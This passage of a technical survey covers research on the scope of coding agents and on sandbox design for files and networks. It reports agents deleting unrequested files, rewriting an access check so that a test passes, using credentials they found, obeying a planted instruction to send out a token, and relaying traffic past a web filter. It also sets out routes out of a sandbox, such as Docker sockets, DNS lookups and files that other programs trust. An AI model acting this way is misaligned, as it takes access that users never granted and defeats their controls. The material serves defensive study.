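The rates at which models attempt changes are less certain than the zero. The zero comes from ordinary code that compares a setting's name with a list, so it should not vary much between models. Attempt rates depend on the model, and the evidence for them is thin. Hossain and Mahmud studied two main models, neither with extended reasoning, and repeated the run on only one. They put the effective sample for each type of request closer to six than 36, because repeated passes of the same request tend to give the same result.

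The Dispach harness itself also had a fault. From the second model call onward in each turn, it placed the user's message after the actions taken in response to it. The first call was unaffected, but counts that depend on later calls may change when the experiment is repeated.

A small pilot in October 2026 suggests that the behaviour occurs in more than one company's models. With no protection, Claude Haiku 5.5 saved a protected value in 5 of 11 cases and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 8 of 11. With the floor, the two models attempted a protected change in 15 of 24 cases and saved none. Each request ran only once per condition, so these figures indicate the direction of the effect but are not reliable rates.

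### Counting attempts apart from outcomes

If an experiment ends with no harmful changes, either the safeguard stopped them or the agent never tried to make any. The share of cases that end in a harmful change is the product of two other shares:

share of cases with a saved change = share of cases with an attempt × share of those attempts that succeed

The unprotected agent tried to widen its access in 25 of 72 cases and succeeded all 25 times. With the floor in place, the agent tried in 65 of 167 cases and never succeeded. Those 65 failed attempts show that the floor had some effect.

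Hossain and Mahmud give a contrasting example from Dispach's own tests. Another Dispach safeguard blocks risky writes after the agent reads untrusted text. A test gave the agent six hostile web pages, and no harmful write occurred in three runs on two models. But the agent never attempted one, so the second factor is 0/0, which is undefined, and the test would have produced the same perfect score without the safeguard.

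The attempt rate also roughly indicates how often agents would make protected changes if the safeguard failed. With the floor, agents attempted such changes in 39% of cases, close to the 35% of cases in which the main model saved them with no protection. The match is only approximate, because an agent that is refused may try again or give up, while one that succeeds at once has no reason to do either.

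### Overeager action on harmless tasks

The remaining experiments measure actions outside scope, not changes to the agent's settings. Scope here means what the user had authorized, because the researchers had switched off the agents' permission prompts in most of these experiments.

*Overeager Coding Agents* defines an overeager action formally. Let A be the set of actions that the request authorizes, openly or by implication. Let W be whatever an action changes, R whatever it reads, and K a fixed list of sensitive places such as login keys and the record of past commands. An action a is overeager if

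a ∉ A and (W ≠ ∅ or R ∩ K ≠ ∅)

An unauthorized action thus counts if it changes anything or reads something sensitive. Merely proposing a deletion does not.

In one scenario, the user casually asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth is named like an old leftover but holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent deletes the two rubbish files and asks about the rest. Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted all five. A test that checked only whether the rubbish was gone would have counted this as a success.

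The benchmark contains 500 such scenarios, and the researchers made about 7,500 runs with Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands on six underlying models. They recorded shell commands and the use of the agents' built-in file tools separately, because a log of shell commands alone would not include edits made through the built-in editor. They also compared the files before and after each run. They then used fixed rules to determine whether the agent had fallen into any of the scenario's traps.

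One paper tested how much a stated boundary helps, using 76 scenarios in two versions that differed only in a paragraph setting out what the user consented to. Removing the paragraph raised the rate of overeager behavior from 0.0% to 17.1% for Claude Code running GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 15.8% on Sonnet 4.6, and from 3.9% to 21.1% on MiniMax-M2.7. The paper treats this mainly as a warning to test designers that if the prompt spells out the boundary, the agent can match its text instead of inferring what the user would want.

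Stating the scope probably helps, but nobody should expect it to bring the rate of overeager behavior to zero on ordinary work. The 76 paired scenarios were hand-picked, and the paper describes their result as an upper limit on the effect. The effect was much smaller in the full benchmark, where the wording of the task, the number of files and the traps also varied. Claude Code with GLM-4.6 was overeager in 14.4% of the benchmark's scenarios that said nothing about scope and 11.8% of those that marked things as out of scope. With MiniMax-M2.7, the rates were 13.2% and 10.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

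The choice of product made a larger difference. Sonnet 4.6 was overeager in 1.1% of runs inside OpenHands and 27.7% inside Claude Code, although both products completed a similar share of tasks across the models tested. The paper attributes the gap to OpenHands stopping to ask before it continues. That explanation is plausible but unproven, because the researchers had turned off OpenHands's confirmation setting and each product gives the model its own standing instructions. Newer versions have since replaced those tested, so the ranking may no longer hold. The result still shows that a model that behaves well in one product may behave worse in another.

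The absolute rates may be somewhat overstated. Two people reviewed a sample of 50 runs. They upheld 19 of the 25 that the rules had flagged as overeager and found none that the rules had missed. All six false alarms came from one type of scenario.

Overeager actions include more than deletions. In one recorded run, the user asked the agent to make a failing test pass. The test failed because the program's access check refused it, so the agent rewrote the check to let everyone through. In another run, the user asked the agent to deploy a service, and the agent searched the command history for a database password and used it.

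*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found similar behaviour on routine jobs such as removing a file, moving a function or running a test. On file-management tasks with GPT-5, the open-source agent smolagents deleted files it hadn't been asked to delete in 24% of samples, and OpenHands did so in 16.5%. Most of the models tested are now old. Do and colleagues argue that these are failures to control actions rather than gaps in knowledge, so the remedy should be in the agent's tools rather than its prompt. Their remedy cut misbehaviour by 52% for smolagents and 32% for OpenHands, but it adds written guidelines as well as new tools, so those totals don't show that the tools caused the reduction.

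### When the instruction leaves the target unclear

A written limit cannot help with something it does not mention, and users often leave out important details. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, using tasks from the operation of live software systems, such as deleting old branches of code, rolling back a release or silencing an alert. They based 69 types of task on documented incidents, known vulnerabilities or the behaviour of real tools. They wrote 32 versions of the instruction for each type, keeping the environment and the correct action the same, for a total of 2,208 prompts.

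The versions varied in how clearly the user stated the action, how precisely they identified its target, and whether a mistake would affect a contained test area or a shared live system. A vague target might be "the old one" when several things fit that description. A program written for each task compared the state of the system before and after the agent acted, and checked whether the agent had touched the wrong object or done more than the task needed.

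Across the five tested combinations of agent and model, the agent overstepped in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, and in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which it acted at all. The paper's abstract gives the higher range as a share of "runs" without that qualification, which makes the result look worse than it is.

Agents' accuracy depended most on how clearly the instruction identified the target. When it identified the target uniquely, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were fully correct. When the target was described most vaguely, only 8.6% were, and the agent acted on the wrong object in 75.1%. Vague wording about the action had a smaller effect, reducing the share of correct runs from 50.9% to 29.4%. Apparently agents can often carry out a loosely worded request correctly if it could refer to only one thing.

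Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would affect a shared system (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). By contrast, a person unsure which database to delete would normally be more careful with the live one.

Refusals were also rare, at most 2.5% of runs in any combination of model and agent, so the useful alternative to guessing was asking the user. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% of runs inside the open-source agent OpenCode and 44.5% inside Claude Code. DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs inside Codex but only 10.5% inside OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model an explicit way to do it, though they did not test this.

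These percentages don't predict how often agents will cause accidents, because the researchers made most of the prompts vague on purpose, turned off confirmation and used simulated versions of the heavier services. The scoring also accepted only one action per task, so it could penalize a reasonable alternative. Comparisons within the benchmark are more reliable because only the instruction changed.

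### A rules file and a gate

Many teams give coding agents a file of rules in the project and treat it as a security control. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) set out to compare such a file with an enforced limit. He published his hypotheses and analysis code before the experiment so that he could not choose the analysis after seeing the results.

The access part of the study tested Claude Code, Codex, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model, all with permission prompts off. Each agent worked in small projects that contained one of four temptations. The first was a forbidden older route that would have worked when a permitted service refused a request. The second was a more powerful credential in a nearby file when the job's own credential had expired. The third was a planted instruction to send the agent's access token to another address. The fourth was a note in the project recommending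 an invented software package that the task did not need.

Each agent faced each temptation in three versions of five projects: one with no file, one with the rules file, and one with a neutral file of similar length that contained no checkable rules. For these tests, the rules file included a rule about the relevant boundary. The enforced limit was a gate, a simple filter with no language model that sat between the agent and a mock service. It compared each request with a fixed list and blocked and logged anything forbidden.

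With the gate in place, agents tried to cross a boundary in 5 of 90 steps, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it. All five attempts came from OpenCode with DeepSeek, and the gate blocked all 11 requests involved. Claude Code and Codex made no forbidden requests in their 60 steps.

These results cannot settle whether the rules file works. Dhuri had planned to run the projects with no file and with the rules file, and to run each setup once without the gate and once with it. Because of an error in his script, the three temptations that involved the mock service were run only with the gate, so nobody knows how often agents would have crossed those boundaries if the gate had not been there, with or without the rules. The sample was also too small for a difference of 3 attempts against 2 to mean anything, since his analysis plan required at least 20 runs in each group for a verdict and there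 were 15.

The neutral file gives some idea of how agents behave without a gate. In 7 of 45 runs, a request that the gate would have blocked reached the mock service, and the service itself refused the agent in 3 of those runs. On the plan's stricter measure, which also covers the invented package, agents crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. Two of these were Codex runs, although Codex had made no attempt when the gate was in place.

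In one comparison, the rules may have changed OpenCode's behaviour, though five runs per condition are too few to establish an effect. OpenCode used the powerful credential it had found in all 5 runs without a file and in 4 of 5 with the neutral file. The rules file told it never to use a credential it hadn't been given for the task. With that file, it sent the credential in only 1 of 5 runs, with a forbidden request that the gate stopped before it reached the service.

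The agents' final messages show that they can break a rule they have read and even recognized. In the run just mentioned, OpenCode sent seven forbidden requests to a destructive function, then reported that the rules file required a second person to confirm such a call. In another run, with the neutral file, it sent its token to the planted address. It reported that the instruction was odd, but explained that it had complied because the address belonged to the local service.

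Rules can also lower an agent's performance when it applies them strictly. In a separate set of ordinary programming tasks, the rules file required certain operations to check for a key that stops a repeated request from taking effect twice. It also told agents to do exactly what the task asked. Three agents read the first rule loosely, but Codex applied it even where the task had not mentioned it, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. Its reading was defensible, and Dhuri did not plan the conflict. The same file therefore affected agents differently, whereas the gate applied the same list to all of them.

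The gate is also limited, because it stops only what someone has thought to list. Dhuri could write a complete list because he had built the temptations himself.

### Whether instructions are enough for well-behaved models

The argument for relying on instructions is that a capable, well-trained model follows clear rules, so enforcement adds inconvenience for little benefit. Some evidence supports this. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, crossed none of Dhuri's boundaries in 60 runs, with or without the gate. In Hossain and Mahmud's preliminary tests, the requests did not yet give the agent permission to change its settings, and the configuration tool's description told it not to do so on its own initiative. The main model obeyed and changed nothing. Dhuri also cites work by Xu and Wu in which adding one sentence raised the share of agents' choices that followed a project's current code,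 rather than an outdated instruction file, from 4.2% to 91.4%.

However, the absence of boundary crossings in so few runs is weak evidence of safety. If 60 independent runs produce no crossing, the true crossing rate could still be nearly 5% per run, at the 95% confidence level. Even at a rate of 1%, an agent that performs 100 such tasks has a 63% chance of crossing a boundary at least once. The runs also covered only twenty small projects.

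A bigger difficulty is that the model's obedience caused the changes of scope. In the main Dispach experiment, the user gave general permission to change settings and asked for something useful, and the model complied. Better training in following instructions might not prevent this, because the user's request and the developer's prohibition were both instructions. The model had to notice that they conflicted, and it did so reliably only when they used the same words. A prohibition written in advance can't anticipate every way a user might describe a goal.

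A model's behaviour can also vary from one setting to another. Sonnet 4.6 behaved very differently in two products, and Codex stayed within Dhuri's boundaries in one part of his study but not in another. A team that changes its harness, model or prompt wording would have to test its written rules again. A check on the agent's resulting change or request depends much less on these. Dhuri reports one direct comparison from ContextCov, which turns a project's written rules into checks outside the model. Compliance was 88.3% with the checks and 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt.

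The results are therefore evidence against relying on instructions to protect the limits themselves. Those limits depend on a short list of settings that is easy to check, and a single mistake there can remove every later restriction. The results are much weaker evidence against instructions about how to behave inside the limits. If the web shop agent may write anywhere in `shop`, neither the sandbox nor a floor on its settings will stop it from deleting the wrong file there. It would need a clear instruction, or to know when to ask. Ji and colleagues recommend naming the exact object to act on, which takes the user a few words, and keeping a person involved when the task affects shared live systems.

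## Filesystem access

An agent's filesystem scope consists of the files it may read (R), the files it may change (W) and the programs it may run (X). These sets need not match. To repair the web shop's test, the agent may have to read `shared` and run programs from the system folders while changing files only in `shop`. A protected path is a subtraction from W. If P is the set of protected files inside `shop`, then

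W = shop \ P

The sets have to contain actual files, because one file can have several names. A symbolic link is a file that redirects programs to another location, so `shop/lib` could lead to a folder outside `shop`. Resolving a path means following every link and expanding every shorthand, such as `..` for the parent folder, to find the true location. A write to a path p is within scope if resolve(p) ∈ W.

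X restricts less than it seems to, because an interpreter such as Python only has to read a script to run it. An agent that may run Python can therefore run any script in R. W covers several operations that the kernel treats separately, including changing a file's contents, emptying it, renaming it and deleting it. Landlock has rights for each, but the first two versions of its interface could not deny emptying a file (Salaün, *Landlock*, 2026). With a kernel that old, an agent without write access to `shared` could still wipe the library. Salaün advises ordinary programs to use whatever protection the kernel offers, but a harness that is meant to guarantee a limit should check the interface version first and refuse to start if the kernel can't enforce that limit.

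### How the kernel checks a write

Suppose a test script in the web shop tries to write to a file in `shared`. With Landlock, a launcher sets up the restrictions before the script starts. It lists the kinds of operation to control, and Landlock will refuse all of these unless a rule allows them. The launcher then opens the folder `shop` and attaches a rule that allows writing there. The rule belongs to the folder itself, so it applies whatever name the script uses to reach the folder. Finally, the launcher sets no_new_privs, applies the rules to itself and starts the script.

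When the script asks to open the file in `shared` for writing, the kernel resolves the path and looks for a rule on the file or on any folder above it. It finds none that allows writing, so it returns an error. For a file in `shop`, it would have returned a file descriptor, a handle the script can use to write. The kernel checks permission when it opens the file, not at each write, so holding a handle is itself a form of access. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a flaw of this kind in runc, a program that starts containers. A handle to a folder on the host machine leaked, and a malicious container could use it to reach the host's files. The flaw, CVE-2024-21626, has been patched.

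Bubblewrap, another Linux tool, changes which folders are visible to the script. According to Arch Linux's *bwrap* manual page, it starts with an empty filesystem in memory, which the launcher's options fill. A launcher might add the system folders as read-only and `shop` as writable. It could also add `shared` as read-only, in which case the kernel blocks the script's write to it, or leave `shared` out, so that the folder doesn't exist for the script.

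On macOS, Codex starts each command through Apple's sandbox launcher with a Seatbelt profile that matches the user's chosen mode. The system checks each file operation against that profile, but Seatbelt does not change the command's view of the disk.

Protected paths are harder to set up in Landlock than in bubblewrap. A Landlock layer allows an operation if any rule on the file or a folder above it allows it. Once a rule makes `shop` writable, a stricter rule on a subfolder cannot remove that access, so the launcher must instead list the writable subfolders one by one. Bubblewrap can mount the subfolder read-only inside the writable folder. The read-only mount also stops a process from changing the permission bits of a file its user owns, which Landlock cannot yet do. Changing those bits would not let the script write to the file, since Landlock would still block opening it for writing,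 but it might expose the file to other people on the machine.

Moving a file can also change who may write to it, as when an agent moves a settings folder to a place where it can write. Landlock refuses moves between folders by default. Even when the rules permit such moves, the kernel blocks any that would increase access to the file. A kernel flaw, since fixed, let some moves increase access after a folder had been moved out of the mounted area it belonged to.

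All these limits pass to child processes. A build can start hundreds of programs, and if they started without limits, any script could escape by starting another program. Linux copies a process's Landlock restrictions to every process and thread it creates, and a process inside bubblewrap's view starts its children in the same view. The no_new_privs setting prevents a program from gaining the rights of its file's owner when it runs, which bubblewrap's developers call the traditional way out of such confinement.

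Child processes and threads inherit a new Landlock limit, but threads that were already running do not receive it unless the launcher requests this, which the interface has supported since version 8. A background service that was running before the agent started is not the agent's child, so it keeps its own access even when it acts on the agent's request.

### Admitting a new filesystem

The simplest addition to W is another folder, such as `shared`. The harness resolves the path so that whoever approves it sees the true location, then adds it to W. Codex calls these folders writable roots. Neither Landlock nor bubblewrap can add the folder for a command that is already running, so the harness has to rerun the failed command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) argues that this suits agents badly because their needs are unpredictable.

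A mount attaches a disk, or a second view of an existing folder, at some path. An agent that could create mounts could make `shared` appear inside `shop`. Landlock therefore bars restricted processes from mounting anything, so the launcher has to create any mounts. Landlock's rules for a folder still apply when the launcher mounts a second view of it, but they don't carry over to an overlay, which merges two folders into one. The kernel treats the merged folder as a separate set of files, so the launcher must write rules for it explicitly.

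On a network share, another computer determines which file a name refers to, so the local kernel may check one file and change a different one. Zed's *Sandboxing* describes a related problem in the Zed code editor on Windows, where the agent's sandbox runs inside a Linux system that reaches the Windows drive through something like a network share. Zed's developers could not exploit the weakness in tests, but they found no documentation that rules it out, and the editor warns the user. It is safer to copy the needed files to a local folder and give the agent the copy.

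A local socket is an entry in the filesystem through which programs on the same machine communicate. Connecting to one doesn't change any files, but the program at the other end may have much more access than the agent. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* gives the example of Docker, which runs containers. An agent that can connect to Docker's socket effectively has access to the whole host, because Docker becomes a confused deputy that uses its own access on the agent's behalf.

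A harness should block Unix sockets by default and allow one only if it would be acceptable for the agent to do everything the service behind it can do. Zed's sandbox blocks them, and the proxy in Codex allows none until the user lists them. On Linux, Claude Code blocks them only with an optional filter. Landlock could not restrict connections to sockets with a path until version 9 of its interface.

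### Codex, Claude Code and OpenShell

The table compares OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, with the two coding agents. It draws on OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Anthropic's page on its sandbox and NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference*.

| | Codex | Claude Code, sandbox on | OpenShell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writable by default | The current folder and temporary folders | The current folder | Only what the policy lists, typically a work folder and a temporary one |
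| Readable | A profile can deny chosen files | The whole computer, apart from certain denied folders | Only what the policy lists |
| Protected paths | `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` | Claude Code's settings files, and the hooks and configuration of a Git folder that several working copies share | Folders that the policy lists as read-only |
| What can change during a session | The user can switch the sandbox mode or approve a command outside the sandbox | The user can approve a command outside the sandbox, unless strict mode is on | Network rules, but no file limits |

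The products differ in the last row mainly because they put the sandbox in different places. Codex and Claude Code apply it to each command, so the next command can start with wider limits, although a running one cannot widen its own. OpenShell confines the agent process itself, and an administrator must destroy the sandbox and create a new one to change its file limits. This is stricter and also covers the agent's built-in file editor, but like any fixed limit, it can block work that turns out to need more access.

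If a developer lets a failed command run again outside the sandbox, the command gets all of the developer's own access for as long as it runs. When the web shop's build only needs to write one file in `shared`, the developer can instead add `shared` to the writable folders, which gives the build write access to just that folder. Anthropic recommends this for tools that need a specific location, and administrators can disable unsandboxed retries.

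Claude Code also has broad read access by default, including to the files where programmers keep login keys and cloud passwords, unless the user adds them to a list of denied paths. OpenShell blocks reading by default unless a path is explicitly allowed, and it also rejects a policy that makes the whole disk writable. Since OpenShell enforces its lists with Landlock, an administrator should check that no folder meant to be read-only is inside a writable one.

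OpenShell's default is looser when it can't apply all its Landlock rules. If the kernel doesn't support Landlock, OpenShell logs a warning and continues without it. If a listed folder is missing, OpenShell skips it and applies the other rules. Skipping a folder doesn't widen access, because Landlock denies anything the rules don't allow, but continuing without Landlock removes that protection. A stricter setting stops the sandbox from starting in either case.

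Claude Code combines the lists of writable folders from the user, the project and the organisation, so a project's settings file can add writable folders as well as remove them. An organisation can impose its own lists of readable paths and network domains, but it cannot stop a developer from adding to the list of commands that run outside the sandbox. An agent's access therefore depends heavily on who can write the settings files, and the sandbox blocks commands run inside it from changing any of them.

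### Files that other programs trust

If an agent can write to a file that a program outside the sandbox will later run or take instructions from, it can use that program's wider permissions to do things it could not do itself. The kernel would block neither the write nor the program's later actions, because each is permitted and the kernel would treat them as unrelated.

Shell start-up files belong to T because the shell runs them whenever the user opens a terminal. Repository hooks also belong to T because they are scripts that Git, the usual tool for tracking versions of code, runs at events such as a commit. An agent's settings are in T because the harness applies them, so an agent editing its own settings is a special case of the same problem. Zhong and colleagues found several public reports of agents changing an editor's security settings, which was possible because the settings were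 in a project folder the agents could write to.

The remedy is to protect the files in T, so that W ∩ T is empty. Codex makes `.git` and the folders that hold its own configuration read-only. Zed keeps Git's files read-only inside the sandbox even if the user has approved writing to the whole disk, so a sandboxed command can't make a commit. For projects with several working copies, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands write to the shared Git folder so that commits work, but blocks writes to the hooks and configuration, which can make Git run other programs.

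For a coding agent, however, W ∩ T can never be empty. Zed points out that the agent may have good reason to edit a project's build file, which the user will later run in an ordinary terminal. Some language servers, which check code as the programmer types, also run parts of the project automatically. Making these files read-only would stop the work. Zed recommends reading the changes before committing them and turning off language servers that execute project code. Developers can also run the build in a separate sandbox, which works better than review when the change is long.

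The trusting program may have flaws of its own. CVE-2025-53773 was a command-injection flaw in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio 2022, which let the software run text as a command instead of treating it as data. Rashidi, who checked the entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, gives its severity as 7.8 out of 10. Version 17.14.12 fixed it.

### Links, and changes between check and use

A harness that compares path names before resolving them can approve the wrong file. For example, it might allow a write to `shop/lib` because the path begins with `shop`, even though `lib` is a link to a folder elsewhere. Resolving the path first and comparing the result prevents this. In Git projects where `.git` is a small file pointing to the real Git folder, Codex resolves the pointer and protects both the file and the folder.

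A path can change after the harness resolves it, so resolving it once is not enough. The harness may find that `shop/lib` is an ordinary folder, and another process may then replace it with a link before the write. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Zed's developers close it by opening the file or folder during the check and keeping the handle, which still refers to the same object even if the path later leads elsewhere. The launcher similarly attaches Landlock's rules to folders it has opened. Salaün warns that programs outside the kernel that enforce limits on kernel resources are prone to such gaps, because they act on their own copy of the system's state. This is a good reason to leave the final check to the kernel.

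A sandbox can also fail to protect files that don't exist yet. On Linux, Zed's sandbox determines which files to protect when it starts, so if a folder has no Git files at that moment, a command could create them later. Codex protects `.agents` and `.codex` only if they exist as folders. A launcher can reserve the protected names before the command starts, or the harness can treat any such file that appears during a session as untrusted.

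The agent's own reasoning can create a much longer gap. An agent may read a configuration file, spend several minutes on other steps, and then act on what it read even though the file has since changed. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) studies this problem with a benchmark of 66 tasks. Three countermeasures together reduced the rate of such flaws in the agents' runs from 12% to 8%: rewriting the prompt, monitoring whether the state had changed, and fusing tools so that less can happen between check and use. A kernel handle can guarantee that a program writes to the file it checked, but not that the agent's knowledge of the contents is up to date.

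### Project files that take effect too early

Coding agents usually ask whether the user trusts a folder when they first open it. Asking doesn't protect the user if files in the folder have already taken effect. Claude Code has had two flaws of this kind. Versions before 1.0.111, when started in an untrusted folder, could run a project's code before the user accepted the trust dialog (CVE-2025-59536). Version 2.0.65 fixed a second flaw, which let a malicious project extract data, including the user's Anthropic access keys, before the user confirmed trust (CVE-2026-21852).

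In the first flaw, the use came before the check, although Rashidi regards it as another gap between check and use. The fix is for the harness to read nothing from the project that can run code, change settings or open connections until the user has answered. This matters more in products where project settings can add writable folders. Codex may start in read-only mode until the user trusts the folder, which also limits the damage if the harness loads something too soon.

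### What 290 misuse reports contain

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, published between February 2024 and March 2026 and covering 13 harnesses. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack and 83 pointed out a weakness without showing an effect. In the first two groups, 44% of cases involved overwriting or otherwise changing files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent.

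Harm extended beyond the project folder in 42% of the cases. In most of the others, the agent damaged files it was meant to work on, so confining its writes to the project would not have prevented the damage.

Zhong and colleagues found a failure by the model in 168 reports, by the harness in 218, and in the user's review in 105, with some reports having more than one of these causes. In 77 reports, a shell command did something the harness had forbidden its built-in file tools to do. In 41, the sandbox either blocked legitimate work, such as running test suites, or left valuable files exposed inside its boundary. Some users whose work was blocked turned the sandbox off.

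The list of causes is more useful than the percentages, which show what people report rather than how often agents cause harm. Nobody knows how many sessions ended without trouble, people are more likely to write about a wiped drive than a wrongly edited line, and popular products attract more reports. An agent also labelled most of the reports initially, although the researchers reviewed its work.

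### Staged and reversible writes

YoloFS is a Linux filesystem that sits between the agent and the disk. When the agent changes a file, YoloFS saves the new version in a separate store and leaves the original unchanged. It keeps a map in memory that links each changed path to a stored version, to a file elsewhere on the original disk, or to nothing if the agent deleted it. The agent sees the disk as if its changes had been made to it. At the end of the session, the user reviews the changes and commits them to the disk or discards them.

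YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to an earlier snapshot if something looks wrong. YoloFS keeps the abandoned history, so the agent cannot hide a mistake from the user by going back to an earlier snapshot.

Staging can't undo reading a secret, so YoloFS checks access to sensitive paths beforehand. Each path has a rule, such as allow, read-only, deny or ask, and a subfolder's rule overrides that of its parent folder. If the rule is ask, YoloFS pauses the command mid-operation until the user answers, and denies access if no answer comes in time. The command then continues without a restart, which neither Landlock nor bubblewrap allows. The kernel recognises processes on the agent's side and stops them from changing rules, answering requests or committing staged changes, so the agent can't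 widen its own access by these routes.

Zhong and colleagues gave agents 11 routine jobs, such as checking code style or cleaning up old files, in which the command secretly did damage. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 let the damage happen in ten jobs and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, the same agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In one of these, a code-formatting tool had deleted two documents, and the agent went back to the earlier snapshot and then read the tool's script. In the other three, the agent accepted the changes as part of the job. For example, one deployment script copied the source folder and then deleted the original. The original files were still on the disk in all 11 cases because the user had not committed any changes.

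The researchers kept the projects small, at 10 to 41 lines of code, so that an agent could easily spot an unexpected change. An agent would probably miss more in a project with thousands of files. The test didn't measure whether users would catch the three cases that the agent accepted.

On 112 simple file operations, YoloFS cut the average number of questions Claude Code users would face from 0.9 to 0.4 per task, and the success rate was 99% with it and 98% without it. Codex also averaged 0.4 questions and completed every task, so YoloFS didn't interrupt users less often than Codex. But its questions are more precise, because they name a file and an operation, while Codex shows a command that can be hundreds of characters long. The test software approved every request, so these results don't measure how well people decide what to approve.

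Staging also helps with files that other programs run without checking. If the web shop agent changes a build file or a shell start-up file, the user's ordinary terminal keeps using the old version until the user commits the new one. The user can therefore spot a dangerous change in the list of changes before anything runs it, but reading the list gets harder as it grows. In a test based on work on the Linux kernel, the final commit covered more than 100,000 files. YoloFS took only 3.5 extra seconds to write them, but no one could review that many by hand, so a developer would need to separate the files that a build generates from those the agent edited.

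## Network access

Network limits have to act before anything leaves the machine, because nobody can take back a request once it has reached another computer. By contrast, a filesystem such as YoloFS can hold back an agent's file changes until the user reviews them.

An agent's network scope, N, is the set of requests it may send. People usually describe N as a list of domains, but a request has more parts than its destination, and a rule can restrict any of them:

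request = (program, host, port, protocol, method, path)

The host is the computer at the other end, and the port is a number that selects one service on it. The protocol is the format the two sides use to communicate. In HTTP, the web's protocol, the method is the kind of operation, such as GET to fetch an item or POST to send one, and the path identifies the item.

The web shop agent has to download libraries from the package registry. A rule that names only the registry's domain would also let the agent publish packages there if it had an account. Adding the allowed HTTP method to the rule can limit the agent to downloads, and adding the program allowed to connect can limit those downloads to the package installer.

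According to NVIDIA, OpenShell's policy has a field for each of these parts. Its read-only level permits GET and two other HTTP methods that normally change nothing on the server. An administrator can put a rule in audit mode, which logs forbidden requests but lets them through, so it is worth checking the mode before relying on a rule to block requests.

Even a read-only request can carry data out, because the agent can put text in the path of a GET request and whoever runs the server can read it. To prevent this, an administrator has to either restrict paths and parameters too, which OpenShell supports, or allow only hosts whose operators are permitted to see the data.

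### One request from the sandbox to the internet

Suppose a test script in the web shop tries to fetch the table of tax rates. The sandbox gives the script no direct route to the internet, only a local socket connected to the proxy outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes this design for Claude Code. A program that ignores the proxy therefore cannot reach the internet, whereas in Wiesen's first Windows prototype it could.

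The script gives the proxy the name of the host to connect to, and the proxy, not the script, should turn that name into a numeric address (name resolution). A lookup can carry data out of the sandbox, because the name can contain data and the request can reach a server run by the domain's owner. A sandbox that blocks web traffic but lets programs look up any name can therefore still leak data.

For the same reason, the proxy should check the name against the allowlist before looking it up. It then resolves the name, checks that the resulting address is outside the company's network, and connects to that address. Resolving the name again before connecting would create a gap between check and use, because the answer might have changed.

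Most web traffic is encrypted. Without decrypting a connection, the proxy can compare the host with a list, but it cannot read the request's method or path, or confirm that the request is for the approved host. OpenShell's proxy decrypts a connection when the rule for that connection requires inspecting HTTP requests. For all other connections, it checks the host, the port and the calling program, and passes the contents through unread.

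The tax-rate address is not on the allowlist, so Claude Code's proxy prompts the user and connects only if the user approves. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for the company's own staff. The policy allows expected destinations, requires approval for unfamiliar ones, and blocks some that the company never wants Codex to reach, such as a site for sharing pasted text. Web searches return pages from OpenAI's cache, so the agent doesn't contact the sites. Codex can also export a log of what the proxy allowed and denied.

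### Why file limits and network limits depend on each other

An agent can leak a secret only if it can both read the secret and send it somewhere. If K is the set of secret files and R the set of files the agent may read, a leak over the network requires

R ∩ K ≠ ∅ and N ≠ ∅

An agent can't leak secrets over the network if it can read no secrets or reach no destinations, but in practice it can usually do some of both. Claude Code's sandbox can read most of the computer by default, so any secret outside the user's list of denied paths could be sent to any domain the user approves. Limiting what the agent can read makes each later network grant safer.

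Anthropic points out that without file limits, an agent could easily escape the sandbox and gain network access. For example, it could add a domain to the proxy's allowlist or have a start-up file make the connection from outside the sandbox.

With both limits on, Claude Code can run many commands without asking. Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. That figure measures convenience and doesn't show how many of the remaining prompts people judged correctly.

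### Network off, domain allowlists and rules for each program

Codex starts with network access off, Claude Code's sandbox uses a domain allowlist, and OpenShell specifies which programs can reach each destination. The table shows how each would handle four requests in the web shop. The allowlist contains only the registry, and the OpenShell rule lets npm, a common package installer, read from it.

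| Request | Network off | Domain allowlist | OpenShell rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm downloads a library | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| npm publishes a package | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| A Python script contacts the registry | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| A script fetches the tax rates | Blocked | The user decides | Blocked until an administrator adds a rule |

Turning the network off is the easiest setting to understand and check, but it blocks requests the task needs, such as a download from a package registry. Adding the registry's domain to an allowlist permits the download, along with everything else the domain offers. This matters more for large sites where anyone can publish, because allowing the domain allows whatever any account publishes there. In May 2026, OpenAI agents whose web access ran through a filtering service set up a relay on a site that hosts its users'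 own programs, and used it to reach other addresses.

OpenShell's rules are the most precise, but their precision depends on the programs listed. NVIDIA's sample policy lets both npm and Node, which runs JavaScript, contact the npm registry. Node has to be listed because npm runs on it, but Node also runs any JavaScript the agent writes, so those scripts get the same access as npm. The sample registry rule also has no HTTP inspection, so the proxy would not block an upload. A rule for a specific program works best when that program does one job and the agent can't give it new code to run.

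### What lies behind an allowed service

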